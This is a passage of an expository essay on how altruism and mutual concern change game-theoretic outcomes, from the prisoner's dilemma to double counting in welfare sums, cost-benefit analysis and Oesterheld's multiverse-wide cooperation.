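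| Ann cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ann defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ben cooperates, Ann gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore *dominant* for her, meaning it is better whatever Ben does. The same is true for Ben, so both defect and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

### Caring is already in the payoffs

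Payoffs in game theory are utilities, so they already include any concern the players have for each other. If the numbers in the table are utilities, Ann prefers defecting on a cooperative Ben to cooperating with him, even after accounting for how much she minds his loss. Being friends with Ben therefore gives her no further reason to cooperate. Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, asks what a game theorist can do in the prisoner's dilemma except make the best reply to the other player. With these utilities, the best reply is to defect, whether the player is an altruist or an egoist.

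In the usual story of the prisoner's dilemma, two criminals each face a year in prison, and testifying takes a year off one's own sentence and adds two to the other's. *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008), by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, calls this story "fake" because few people are indifferent to a partner spending three years in prison. If one criminal cares enough about the other, her payoffs depend on both sentences and she would rather stay silent, so she doesn't face a prisoner's dilemma.

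Yudkowsky replaces the usual story with a game between humanity and a machine that wants only paperclips. Both need the same substance, which can cure a fatal disease or make paperclips. If both cooperate, humanity saves 2 billion lives and the machine gains 2 paperclips. If both grab extra, some of the substance is lost, and they get 1 billion lives and 1 paperclip. If only one grabs extra, it gets 3 billion lives or 3 paperclips, and the other gets nothing. Most people really would prefer to grab extra, because they don't care about paperclips. A reader who teaches game theory replied that payoffs should always include concern for the other player, but that students keep misunderstanding this. Yudkowsky answered that this was his complaint about the usual story.

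Players who care about each other can still face a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that people who rationally pursue *any* goals may all achieve less than if they had not. Suppose Ann and Ben each give the other's utility a weight of 0.5. Their private payoffs are 1.5 each if both cooperate and 0.5 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets −2.5. Solving the equations for their utilities gives the numbers in the table, so they face a true prisoner's dilemma.

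If payoffs already include the players' concern for each other, adding that concern again counts it twice. Suppose the numbers in the table are private payoffs, which leave concern out, and that Ann and Ben each give the other's private payoff 0.2 times the weight of their own. If Ben defects, Ann gets 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 1 by cooperating and 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2 by defecting, so she defects. An economist who mistook these totals for private payoffs would add 0.2 of Ben's total again. Ann would then appear to get 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 2 by cooperating and 1.2 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 by defecting, and the economist would wrongly predict that she cooperates.

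*Conceptual problems with utility functions*, a forum post from 2018, objects that a true dilemma can't exist if utilities contain everything the players value. It argues that resolving a dilemma requires values that the utilities don't already include. But in the prisoner's dilemma, the utilities already determine what each player prefers to do, given the other's choice. The players are in trouble because neither controls the other's choice. Some decision theorists, including Yudkowsky, think that two agents who reason alike should still cooperate, since their choices will match. This argument doesn't require the agents to care about each other.

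### How much do they have to care?

If 5, 3, 1 and 0 are private payoffs, enough caring changes the game. Suppose Ann and Ben both have a care coefficient a, between 0 and 1. Ann then chooses as if her utility were x_A + a × x_B.

| | Ann's utility | a = 0.1 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 + 3a | 3.3 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Only Ann defects | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Only Ben defects | 5a | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
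| Both defect | 1 + a | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

If Ben cooperates, Ann prefers to cooperate when 3 + 3a > 5, or a > 2/3. If Ben defects, she prefers to cooperate when 5a > 1 + a, or a > 1/4. So defecting is dominant when a is below 1/4, and cooperating is dominant when a is above 2/3. Between these values, each does best by doing the opposite of the other.

In this middle range, affection replaces the dilemma with a different problem. At a = 0.5, Ann will cooperate if she expects Ben to defect, even though her private payoff is then 0, less than if both defected. But each would rather be the one who defects, and their utilities don't determine which of them will. If each cooperates at random with probability 2/3, neither can do better by changing that probability, and both will defect one time in nine.

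Caring too much can create a dilemma as well. *Prisoners' Dilemmas and Reciprocal Altruists* (Tilley, 1999) describes two people who weight the other's money at 0.55 and their own at 0.45. In a version of Tilley's game, each can keep or give. If both keep, each has $20. If only one gives, the giver has nothing and the other has $40. If both give, each has $19. Giving is dominant because its weighted total is 22 rather than 20 if the other keeps, and 19 rather than 18 if the other gives. So both give, although both would prefer the outcome in which both keep.

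Equal weights rule out the prisoner's dilemma, because both people then rank every outcome the same way. But Tilley shows that equal weights can also make an easy game harder. Suppose two people get $9 each if they choose the same option. If they choose differently, the one who picked the first option gets $10 and the other gets nothing. Selfish players both pick the first option, which is better whatever the other does. Players who weight both incomes equally want only to match, but they have no reason to expect each other to pick one option rather than the other, so they may fail to match and leave one of them with nothing.

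When people cooperate in experiments, it is hard to tell whether they do so because they care about each other. Binmore reports that slightly more than half of participants cooperate the first time they play a prisoner's dilemma for money. He suggests that they are following habits from everyday life, where they meet the same people again and others punish defectors. When the anthropologist Jean Ensminger ran a related game with the Orma in East Africa, her assistants recognised it as *harambee*, the village collections that pay for things like schools. Villagers enforce contributions to these collections, though nobody enforced contributions in the experiment.

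Binmore also cites two surveys of games in which people contribute money to a shared fund. After enough rounds, about 90% of participants contribute nothing. This suggests that most of them weren't contributing out of strong, unconditional concern for the others. The result is weaker evidence against the idea that people care about those who care about them, because such people would also stop contributing once they met enough free riders. Binmore accepts that most people will make small sacrifices for strangers.

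### When neither love nor hate does any harm

In the dilemma, Ben's choice directly changes Ann's private payoff. Ray and Vohra study games without this direct effect, where each person's utility depends only on their own action and other people's utilities. For example, if Ben practises the piano in another city, this matters to Ann only because it makes him happy or unhappy.

Ray and Vohra prove that, under three conditions, every *Nash equilibrium* is *Pareto optimal*, whether people love each other, hate each other or do some of both. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own action. An equilibrium is Pareto optimal if no other combination of actions would make someone better off and nobody worse off. The first condition is that, whatever actions people choose, the system of utilities is coherent, meaning bounded with exactly one solution. The second is that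 it stays coherent if we hold some people's utilities fixed. The third is that each person's utility varies continuously with other people's.

We can see why when the care coefficients are constant. Ann's utility is (x_A + a × x_B) / (1 − ab), where a is Ann's coefficient and b is Ben's. Here, only Ann's action affects x_A and only Ben's affects x_B, so if ab is less than 1, each does best by maximizing their own private payoff. If they love each other, each also wants the other to do this. If both coefficients are −0.5, Ann would give up as much as 0.5 of her own payoff to cut Ben's by 1, but Ben would accept that cut only if Ann gave up at least 2, so no deal can benefit both.

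The first step of the general proof is to show that, in these games, a player gains by changing their action if and only if they would gain with everyone else's utility held fixed. Suppose an equilibrium gives Ann and Ben a utility of 2 each, but a different pair of actions would give them 3 each. Since neither gains by switching alone, Ann's new action would give her at most 2 if Ben's utility stayed at 2, and Ben's would give him at most 2 if Ann's utility stayed at 2.

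If Ann dislikes Ben, raising his utility from 2 to 3 can't help her, so she can't reach 3. If they like each other, we can keep the new actions fixed, start both utilities at 2, and recalculate them repeatedly. The first round gives each person at most 2, and the numbers never rise after that. Since the utilities are bounded, they converge to a solution no higher than 2 for either person. But 3 and 3 is also a solution for the same actions, and a coherent system has only one solution, so the better pair of actions can't exist.

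Ray and Vohra use a graph to analyze two people whose feelings for each other change from love to hate as the other's utility rises. For larger groups, they remove some people from the game and hold those people's utilities fixed, which is why smaller groups must be coherent too. They also show that when nobody hates anyone, every equilibrium produces the same combination of utilities, which is at least as good for everyone as any other.

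### Whiskey and the prisoner's dilemma

The theorem fails if hatred is too intense. In an example that Bergstrom constructed for Ray and Vohra, Hatfield and McCoy hate each other and enjoy whiskey. Each can drink up to one unit, and his utility is the amount he drinks minus twice the other's utility. The table compares this case with one of milder hatred and lists Hatfield's utility first.

| Who drinks one unit | Care coefficients of −0.5 | Care coefficients of −2 |
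|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only Hatfield | 1.33, −0.67 | −0.33, 0.67 |
| Both | 0.67, 0.67 | 0.33, 0.33 |

With the milder hatred, both men drink, and no other choice would be better for both. With the intense hatred, drinking lowers a man's own utility whatever the other does, so neither drinks, although both would be better off if both did. If only Hatfield drinks, his utility falls from 0 to −0.33 because McCoy becomes so much happier. If McCoy's utility stayed at 0, the drink would raise Hatfield's to 1. The equations have exactly one solution for every choice of drinks, but they are not bounded.

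The prisoner's dilemma breaks the conditions in a similar way. We can write its payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 so that Ben seems to affect Ann only through his utility:

u_A = 7.5 − 1.5 × u_B if Ann cooperates

u_A = 5 − 4 × u_B if Ann defects,

with the same equations for Ben. When both cooperate, the only solution is 3 each, and when both defect, it is 1 each. If only Ann cooperates, she gets 0 and Ben gets 5. These equations reproduce the whole game, but they describe two people whose hatred is as explosive as Hatfield and McCoy's.

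Replacing the straight lines with curves doesn't help. Suppose a continuous, coherent system with the same equations for both players reproduced the game. Since mutual defection is an equilibrium, the first step of the proof implies that cooperating would give Ann at most 1 if Ben's utility were held at 1. Boundedness implies that if his utility were a large negative number, hers would be at least as high as his. By continuity, her utility must equal his at some value no higher than 1. That value is then a solution when both cooperate, but so is 3, so the system isn't coherent. Ray and Vohra find a coherent version of a similar dilemma only by letting one person's utility jump as the other's rises.

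Ray and Vohra don't claim that their theorem covers most real situations or that equilibria are usually efficient. If Ben smokes at dinner, Ann breathes the smoke however she feels about his happiness. Mutual concern might lead him to put out the cigarette, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### Markets and gifts

Heifetz and colleagues reach the same conclusion under the P-matrix condition, which for two people with constant care coefficients requires only that ab be less than 1. They assume that utilities vary smoothly, but they don't require a solution for every combination of actions. Their result covers the case where Ann gives Ben's utility a weight of 2 and he gives hers a weight of −1, which no choice of units makes bounded.

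They also explain why earlier economists had found that people who care about each other can end up with inefficient outcomes. Kenneth Arrow showed this in 1981 for gifts among three people, and David Pearce in 2008 for people who take turns eating from one cake. In both cases, people affect each other directly as well as through their utilities. A gift changes what the recipient has, and eating a slice of cake leaves less for the next person.

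Caring about the same person can put two people in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Ann and Ben each give Cara's utility a weight of 0.6 but don't care about each other, and Cara cares only about herself. A gift of $1 lowers the giver's private payoff by 1 and raises Cara's by 1. Giving alone changes Ann's utility by −1 + 0.6 = −0.4, so she keeps her dollar, and so does Ben. If both gave, Ann and Ben would each gain −1 + 1.2 = 0.2, and Cara would gain 2.

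Markets can fail for a related reason. Heifetz and colleagues put the earlier Romeo and Juliet, with care coefficients of 2 and 0.25, in a market where each starts with one plate of spaghetti and the same amount of money. They can trade at a market price, and each dollar adds 1 to its owner's private payoff. In equilibrium, each keeps one plate and the same amount of money, so their utilities, not counting money, stay at 6 and 2.5.

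Moving about 0.7 of a plate from Romeo to Juliet would make both better off. The paper gives their new utilities as 6.28 and 2.87, though recalculating them gives about 6.31 and 2.88. Each dollar Romeo gave Juliet would also raise his utility by 2 and hers by 1.5. But in this market people can only buy and sell, and selling spaghetti at its market price doesn't make Juliet richer. In this example, the equilibrium would be Pareto optimal if both care coefficients were also below 1. Heifetz and colleagues leave open which economies with mutual caring have efficient markets.

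### How altruism can backfire

If gifts are allowed, people may also exploit a generous person. *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* (Bernheim and Stark, 1988) argues that altruism can lead family members to act in ways that leave them all worse off. It also argues that altruists have trouble enforcing agreements because they may be very reluctant to punish someone who breaks one.

Suppose Ben is selfish and can either work or live off Ann, who gives his utility a weight of 0.5.

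| What happens | Ann's private payoff | Ben's private payoff | Ann's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben works | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Ben doesn't work and Ann supports him | 3 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Ben doesn't work and Ann refuses to help | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Ann moves away and Ben works | 4.5 | 3.5 | 6.25 |

Ann would like to threaten to refuse Ben money, but he knows that she would rather support him than see him with nothing, so he won't work if she stays. Bernheim and Stark point out that altruists may take undesirable actions to discourage exploitation. Here Ann moves to a city where Ben can't ask her for money, even though they will miss each other. If she were selfish, Ben would know that she wouldn't support him, and he would work without her having to leave. Each of their private payoffs would then be 0.5 higher.

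It matters who acts first. An altruist can get the outcome she most wants only by acting after the selfish people, according to the *rotten kid theorem*, or only by acting before them, according to the *Samaritan's dilemma*. *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid* (Dijkstra, 2002) finds that acting last works if and only if a selfish person can't change how much the altruist has to give up to raise his payoff by a given amount. Ben lowers this amount by not working, since 2 from Ann then adds 5 to his payoff. If he were working, the same 2 might add only 2, and she would keep it.

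Dijkstra finds that when acting last fails, the outcome isn't Pareto efficient either. Ann and Ben would both be better off, with a utility of 6 each, if he worked and she gave him the 2 anyway. But once he had worked, she would prefer to keep the 2, so he can't rely on getting it.

Altruists can also harm a large population without anyone exploiting them. In *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*, Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024) study populations in which some people maximise their own payoff and others choose whatever would raise the average payoff, given what everyone is currently doing. They prove that altruists can make the average payoff lower than in a wholly selfish population only if the average payoff curves upwards when plotted against the share of people cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, this harm also requires enough altruists.

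In one of their examples, two cooperators get 21 each, two defectors get 20 each, and when a cooperator meets a defector, they get 1 and 22. A person who switches to cooperating with a defector therefore loses 19, while the defector gains only 2. If a share s of the population cooperates, the average payoff is

18s² − 17s + 20.

If everyone is selfish, everyone defects and gets 20. As more people cooperate, the average payoff falls to a minimum of about 16 when 47% cooperate, and it exceeds 20 only when more than 94% do. At the minimum, a slight change in the share of cooperators has almost no effect on the average, so altruists are indifferent between cooperating and defecting. A cooperation rate of 47% is therefore an equilibrium if at least 47% of the population are altruists, and its average payoff is 20% lower than with no altruists.

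That equilibrium is fragile, because if slightly more people cooperated, every altruist would want to join them. But the population can still do badly when every altruist cooperates. If 60% are altruists and they all cooperate, the average is only about 16.3. Any one altruist who defected would lower it slightly, so they all keep cooperating, even though the average would rise to 20 if they all defected together.

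## Is caring counted twice when utilities are added across people?

Suppose someone else chooses for both Ann and Ben, as a government does when it builds a road, and picks the option with the highest sum of their utilities. Harsanyi's theorem supports adding utilities that describe what is good for each person. But if Ann's utility describes everything she prefers, and she cares about Ben, then what happens to Ben affects the sum twice, through his utility and through hers.

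Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, gives a simple example. One person cares only about his own welfare, while another also gives half weight to his. If Ben is the first and Ann the second, then

u_Ben = w_Ben

u_Ann = w_Ann + 0.5 × w_Ben

u_Ann + u_Ben = w_Ann + 1.5 × w_Ben.

Here w is welfare, measured on a scale that lets us compare the two people. Ben's welfare counts one and a half times and Ann's once. Suppose a policy would raise Ben's welfare by 10 and lower Ann's by 12.

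| | Change for Ann | Change for Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | −12 | +10 | −2 |
| Utility | −12 + 5 = −7 | +10 | +3 |

The policy lowers total welfare but raises total utility. Ann opposes it, even after taking Ben's gain into account. If she were selfish, total utility would fall by 2 and the government would reject the policy, so the government imposes a loss on her only because she cares about Ben.

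Ng concludes that we should add up welfare. That sum already gives Ben's welfare as much weight as Ann's, so her concern for him isn't needed to correct any neglect. Ng compares this to laws against neglecting children, which should make parents give a child's welfare as much weight as their own, but not more.

He also gives an example that doesn't depend on adding. In one outcome, Ann's welfare is 7 and Ben's is 2. In another, Ann's is 2 and Ben's is 6. Each outcome leaves one person at 2, but the other has 7 in the first and 6 in the second. Any rule that favours higher welfare and ignores who has it must therefore rank the first outcome higher. Yet total utility is 10 in the first and 11 in the second.

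Double counting doesn't change the ranking of policies if everyone's welfare is counted equally. If Ben also gave half weight to Ann's welfare, each person's welfare would count one and a half times, and the ranking would be the same as with welfare alone. But double counting can change the ranking when some people have more friends than others. If ten people each give Ben's welfare a weight of 0.1 and nobody cares about Cara, his welfare counts twice as much as hers. If ten neighbours instead each give Ben's welfare a weight of −0.1, his welfare doesn't count at all.

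### Pleasure in other people's happiness

Ng reports that Harsanyi wanted to exclude all "external" preferences from social decisions, even altruistic ones. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin had used this term for preferences about the goods and opportunities other people get. Excluding these preferences removes the double counting and stops Ben's neighbours from cancelling out his welfare by disliking him.

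Ng thinks this excludes too much, because what happens to other people can make us happy or miserable. He calls this effect *minding* and distinguishes it from *concern*, which affects only our preferences, much as Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. If a child dies, the mother's grief may hurt her more than starvation would. Her grief is a separate harm from the child's death, so counting both is not double counting.

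In another of Ng's examples, one of two women has to die, and they draw lots to decide which. They are alike except that one has no close friends and the other has many relatives who would grieve for her. Ng expects most people to hope that the woman with the relatives survives. That hope may seem unfair to the other woman, who is already lonelier, but we can hope for the result that causes less suffering and still insist that both women have an equal chance.

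Whether a policy is worthwhile can depend on how much of the weight Ann gives Ben's welfare is pleasure at his good fortune and how much is concern for him. In the original example, her weight of one half was all concern. Now suppose some or all of it is pleasure. She still loses 12 from the policy before we count that pleasure.

| Part of Ann's half weight that is pleasure | Change in Ann's welfare | Change in total welfare | Change in total utility |
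|---|---|---|---|
| None | −12 | −2 | +3 |
| 0.2 | −10 | 0 | +3 |
| All 0.5 | −7 | +3 | +3 |

Ann's preferences are the same in every row, so a government can't learn from her choices which row describes her.

Some economists have told Ng that only the last row is possible, because anyone who willingly makes a sacrifice for another person must be happier for having made it. Ng answers with a story in which the Devil gives you two seconds to press one of two buttons. The first gives you 1,000 trillion units of happiness and sends everyone else to hell. The second gives you 999 trillion units and gives everyone else a pleasant life. Whichever you press, you will forget this world at once, so you will feel neither guilt nor satisfaction. Ng says most people would press the second button, although they would be happier with the first.

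He hasn't tested this prediction, and people who imagine the choice may be responding to how bad they feel now at the thought of condemning everyone. But the story shows that the economists' claim isn't true by definition, because we can understand choosing the second button while knowing it will make us less happy, and most of us can imagine doing it.

### What friends should pay for a bigger apartment

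Governments often use *cost–benefit analysis* to decide on public projects. They estimate how much each person would be willing to pay for a project and compare the total with the cost. If the total exceeds the cost, there is some way of sharing the cost that makes everyone better off. The government may not share it that way, so passing the test is only a first step towards approving the project.

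Concern for others can account for most of these estimates. Bergstrom cites a survey in Greensboro, North Carolina, in which people said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it for themselves alone. People may exaggerate hypothetical payments like these, but even a much smaller difference could decide whether a project goes ahead.

Bergstrom uses an example of two friends to explain why counting people's concern for each other can go wrong. Alice and Bob could move to an apartment with a study for her and a lounge for him. Each would pay $100 a month for their own room and $50 for the other to have theirs. The extra rent is $250, which is less than the $300 total if their concern for each other is counted, but more than the $200 total if it isn't.

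If they move and split the rent, each pays $125 for a lounge worth $100 to them and so loses $25. Alice gives half weight to Bob's gains and losses, so his loss is as bad for her as losing another $12.50, and the same is true for him. They should stay where they are. The $300 figure is misleading because it includes Alice's pleasure at Bob's enjoyment of the lounge but leaves out her regret at his rent.

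Someone who cares about Bob non-paternalistically, valuing what Bob himself values, cares about his costs as much as his benefits. If a project costs more than the sum of its private values, any way of sharing the cost leaves somebody with a private loss, and concern for others usually can't make up for that. Take the policy that left Ann 12 worse off and Ben 10 better off. Even if Ben gave Ann his whole gain, she would still be 2 worse off and he would be no better off. The policy raises total utility, but no compensation could make both of them willing to accept it.

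Bergstrom proves that if a project passes the test on private values alone, there is a way to pay for it that benefits everyone, because each person gains privately and nobody minds the others' gains. The converse can fail when people are very generous. Suppose Ann gives Ben's private payoff twice the weight of her own. A useless project that costs her $5, combined with a $10 gift from her to Ben, changes her utility by −15 + 20 = 5 and his by 10, so both are better off, but only because of the gift.

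To avoid such cases, Bergstrom starts from situations where no transfer of money would benefit everyone. Suppose a little more street lighting would cost more than people would privately pay for it. Then a little less lighting, with the savings shared out, could make everyone better off. If more lighting could also make everyone better off, we could mix the two plans so that the amount of lighting stayed the same. Everyone would still gain from the transfers of money alone, which contradicts the starting assumption. So in this case no increase in lighting can benefit everyone, however much people care about each other. The argument needs technical assumptions, chiefly that people prefer mixtures to extremes and that extra lighting doesn't get cheaper as the amount grows.

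According to Bergstrom, Milgrom's *Is Sympathy an Economic Value?* (1993) also held that governments should add up private values. The economist Michael Hanemann objected that altruism is as legitimate a reason for valuing something as any other. But Alice's concern about Bob's rent is legitimate too, and once we count both, the apartment is worth moving to only if the extra rent is below $200.

### Caring only about someone's safety

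The result changes if Alice's concern is paternalistic. Suppose she wants Bob to have a lounge but doesn't care how much money he has left. His rent no longer bothers her, so the lounge is worth the full $50 to her. If he feels the same way about her study, each is willing to pay half of any extra rent up to $300. The table shows the highest rent worth paying for different kinds of concern, assuming they split it.

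| What each cares about in the other's life | Highest extra rent worth paying |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $200 |
| The room and the rent, both at half weight | $200 |
| Only the room, at half weight | $300 |
| The room at half weight and the rent at a quarter weight | $240 |
| Only the rent, at half weight | $133 |

Jones-Lee (1991), in *Altruism and the value of other people's safety*, finds the same pattern for projects that save lives. A government should count everything people would pay for others' safety if and only if they care about nothing else in those people's lives. *The Value of Human Life* argues on this basis that government agencies are wrong to ignore what Peter would pay to protect Paul. Whether they are wrong depends on how many people are like this imagined Peter, who would be indifferent if the safety measures left Paul poor. If someone cares about both Paul's safety and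 his money, the government should count some of what they would pay for his safety, but not all of it.

Cost–benefit analysis and Ng's argument can therefore disagree about paternalistic concern. If Alice and Bob each care about the other's room but not the other's rent, and the extra rent is $250, each prefers to move. But if this concern brings them no pleasure, each pays $125 for something that improves their own life by $100. Ng would count only their welfare and advise them to stay. He excludes concern because the sum already includes the other person's welfare. Bergstrom's argument excludes non-paternalistic concern because the benefits and costs it adds cancel, which isn't true of paternalistic concern.

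### Asking people what they would pay

Even when private values are the right ones to add, it is hard to get people to report them. If an analyst asks Alice how much she would pay for the larger apartment, she will say $150. If the analyst adds that Bob would have to pay the same amount, she will say $100.

This second question works because Alice and Bob value their own rooms equally. *On Misrepresentation of Altruistic Preferences in Discrete-Choice Experiments* (Johansson and Kriström, 2021) gives an example in which people's values differ. Considering only her own benefit, an altruist would pay 198 for a small environmental improvement, and the person she cares about would pay 394. A survey asks her to vote on the improvement at a price that both would have to pay. She votes yes at prices up to about 264, because the other person still gains a lot. If the other person valued the improvement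 at only about 132, she would vote yes only up to 159, to spare them the expense.

In theory, the analyst could avoid this by telling the altruist that everyone else will pay exactly what the improvement is worth to them. The others would then neither gain nor lose, and her answer would be her private value. But this requires asking people to name their own amount, and they may answer very high or very low to influence the decision. A yes-or-no question can give them a reason to be honest, but then the altruist's answer depends partly on whether she thinks others would gain or lose. Johansson and Kriström suggest asking one group only about private values and another about everything they care about, and adding questions to identify altruists of this kind.

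### Agreeing to maximise a sum

People can also have self-interested reasons to maximise a sum of utilities. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, considers civilisations that care about what happens in each other's regions but are too far apart to communicate or affect each other's choices. Like Yudkowsky, he expects agents who reason alike to choose alike, so a civilisation that promotes the others' values can expect them to promote its own. He concludes that they should all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utility functions.

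To see why the weights should be the same for all, suppose Ann and Ben can each either keep 10 units of utility or give the other 11. If both give, both have 11. But if each gives the other's utility a weight of 0.8, a gift of 11 counts as only 8.8, so both keep their 10. Whenever people favour themselves, they will miss some exchanges like this. Oesterheld is moderately confident that every biased compromise wastes such opportunities, but says he has no formal proof.

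Ng adds up welfare, but the parties here add up utilities, because each party is trying to get what it wants, whatever that is. A party would have little reason to join an agreement that ignored most of what it wanted.

The agents also have to put their utilities on a common scale, and the obvious method, running everyone's scale from 0 to 1, can leave someone worse off than having no agreement. A millionaire who gave equal weight to a beggar's goals would spend about half her fortune on them and get little in return. The problem can also arise without a difference in wealth. Suppose the outcome one agent wants most is almost never possible, so most decisions change his utility by only 0.01. Another agent only divides outcomes into good and bad, so most decisions change hers by 0.5. Their agreement would nearly always favour her.

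Oesterheld prefers to choose weights that give everyone the same expected gain from the agreement. This still requires comparing gains between people, but everyone gains something even if the comparison is wrong. He also mentions a proposal by Owen Cotton-Barratt to scale each utility function so that it varies by the same amount across outcomes, which gives everyone equal voting power under certain assumptions.

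Sometimes no weights work. Suppose three people share vanilla and strawberry cake, and each person's utility rises in proportion to how much they eat. The weighted sum is highest when each flavour goes entirely to whoever gets the most weighted utility from it. So unless there is an exact tie, at least one person gets no cake, even if another division would have made all three better off.

The timing of the agreement matters too. Suppose Ann gets a utility of 2 from a strawberry cake and 1 from a vanilla cake, and Ben the reverse. A machine will make only one flavour, and each of them can use it to send one cake to themselves or 1.2 cakes to the other. Before they know the flavour, both gain by agreeing to send everything to whoever likes it more. If the flavours are equally likely, each can expect a utility of 2.2, compared with 1.5 if both keep their own cake. But once they learn that the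 cake is vanilla, Ann would be better off without the agreement, because it leaves her with nothing. Oesterheld therefore thinks they should commit before they learn the flavour.

### Does the sum penalise altruists?

Double counting causes a different problem for these agreements. Suppose Ben is selfish, Ann already gives half weight to his private payoff, and they agree to maximise the sum of their utilities. The sum is x_Ann + 1.5 × x_Ben, so a concert ticket worth 12 to Ann and 10 to Ben goes to Ben, although Ann would have got it if she had been selfish too.

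Rescaling can make this worse. If we divide Ann's utility by 1.5 so that her weights add up to 1, it becomes two-thirds of her own payoff plus one-third of Ben's. Ben's payoff then counts twice as much as hers in the sum.

One reply is that Ann isn't penalised, because she cares about Ben and is pleased that he has the ticket. If the purpose of the agreement is to satisfy people's preferences, it makes sense to give less to someone who already gets part of what she wants through others. But Ann gains only 5 in utility when Ben has the ticket, and she would gain 12 from having it herself. People who expect such an agreement would also have a reason to hide their concern for others, or to avoid developing any.

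Giving everyone an equal gain from the agreement doesn't fully solve this. Ann would have given Ben some things even without an agreement, such as a book worth 3 to him and 1 to her, so those gifts don't count towards his gain and Ann gets no credit for them.

The parties could instead add up only private payoffs. Ann would then get the ticket, and caring about Ben would not put her at a disadvantage. Bergstrom recommends the same approach for public projects when concern is non-paternalistic. But the parties can safely leave out Ann's concern for Ben only because the sum already includes his payoff. If she also cares about Cara, who has no part in the agreement, leaving out that concern would exclude Cara entirely rather than prevent her from being counted twice.
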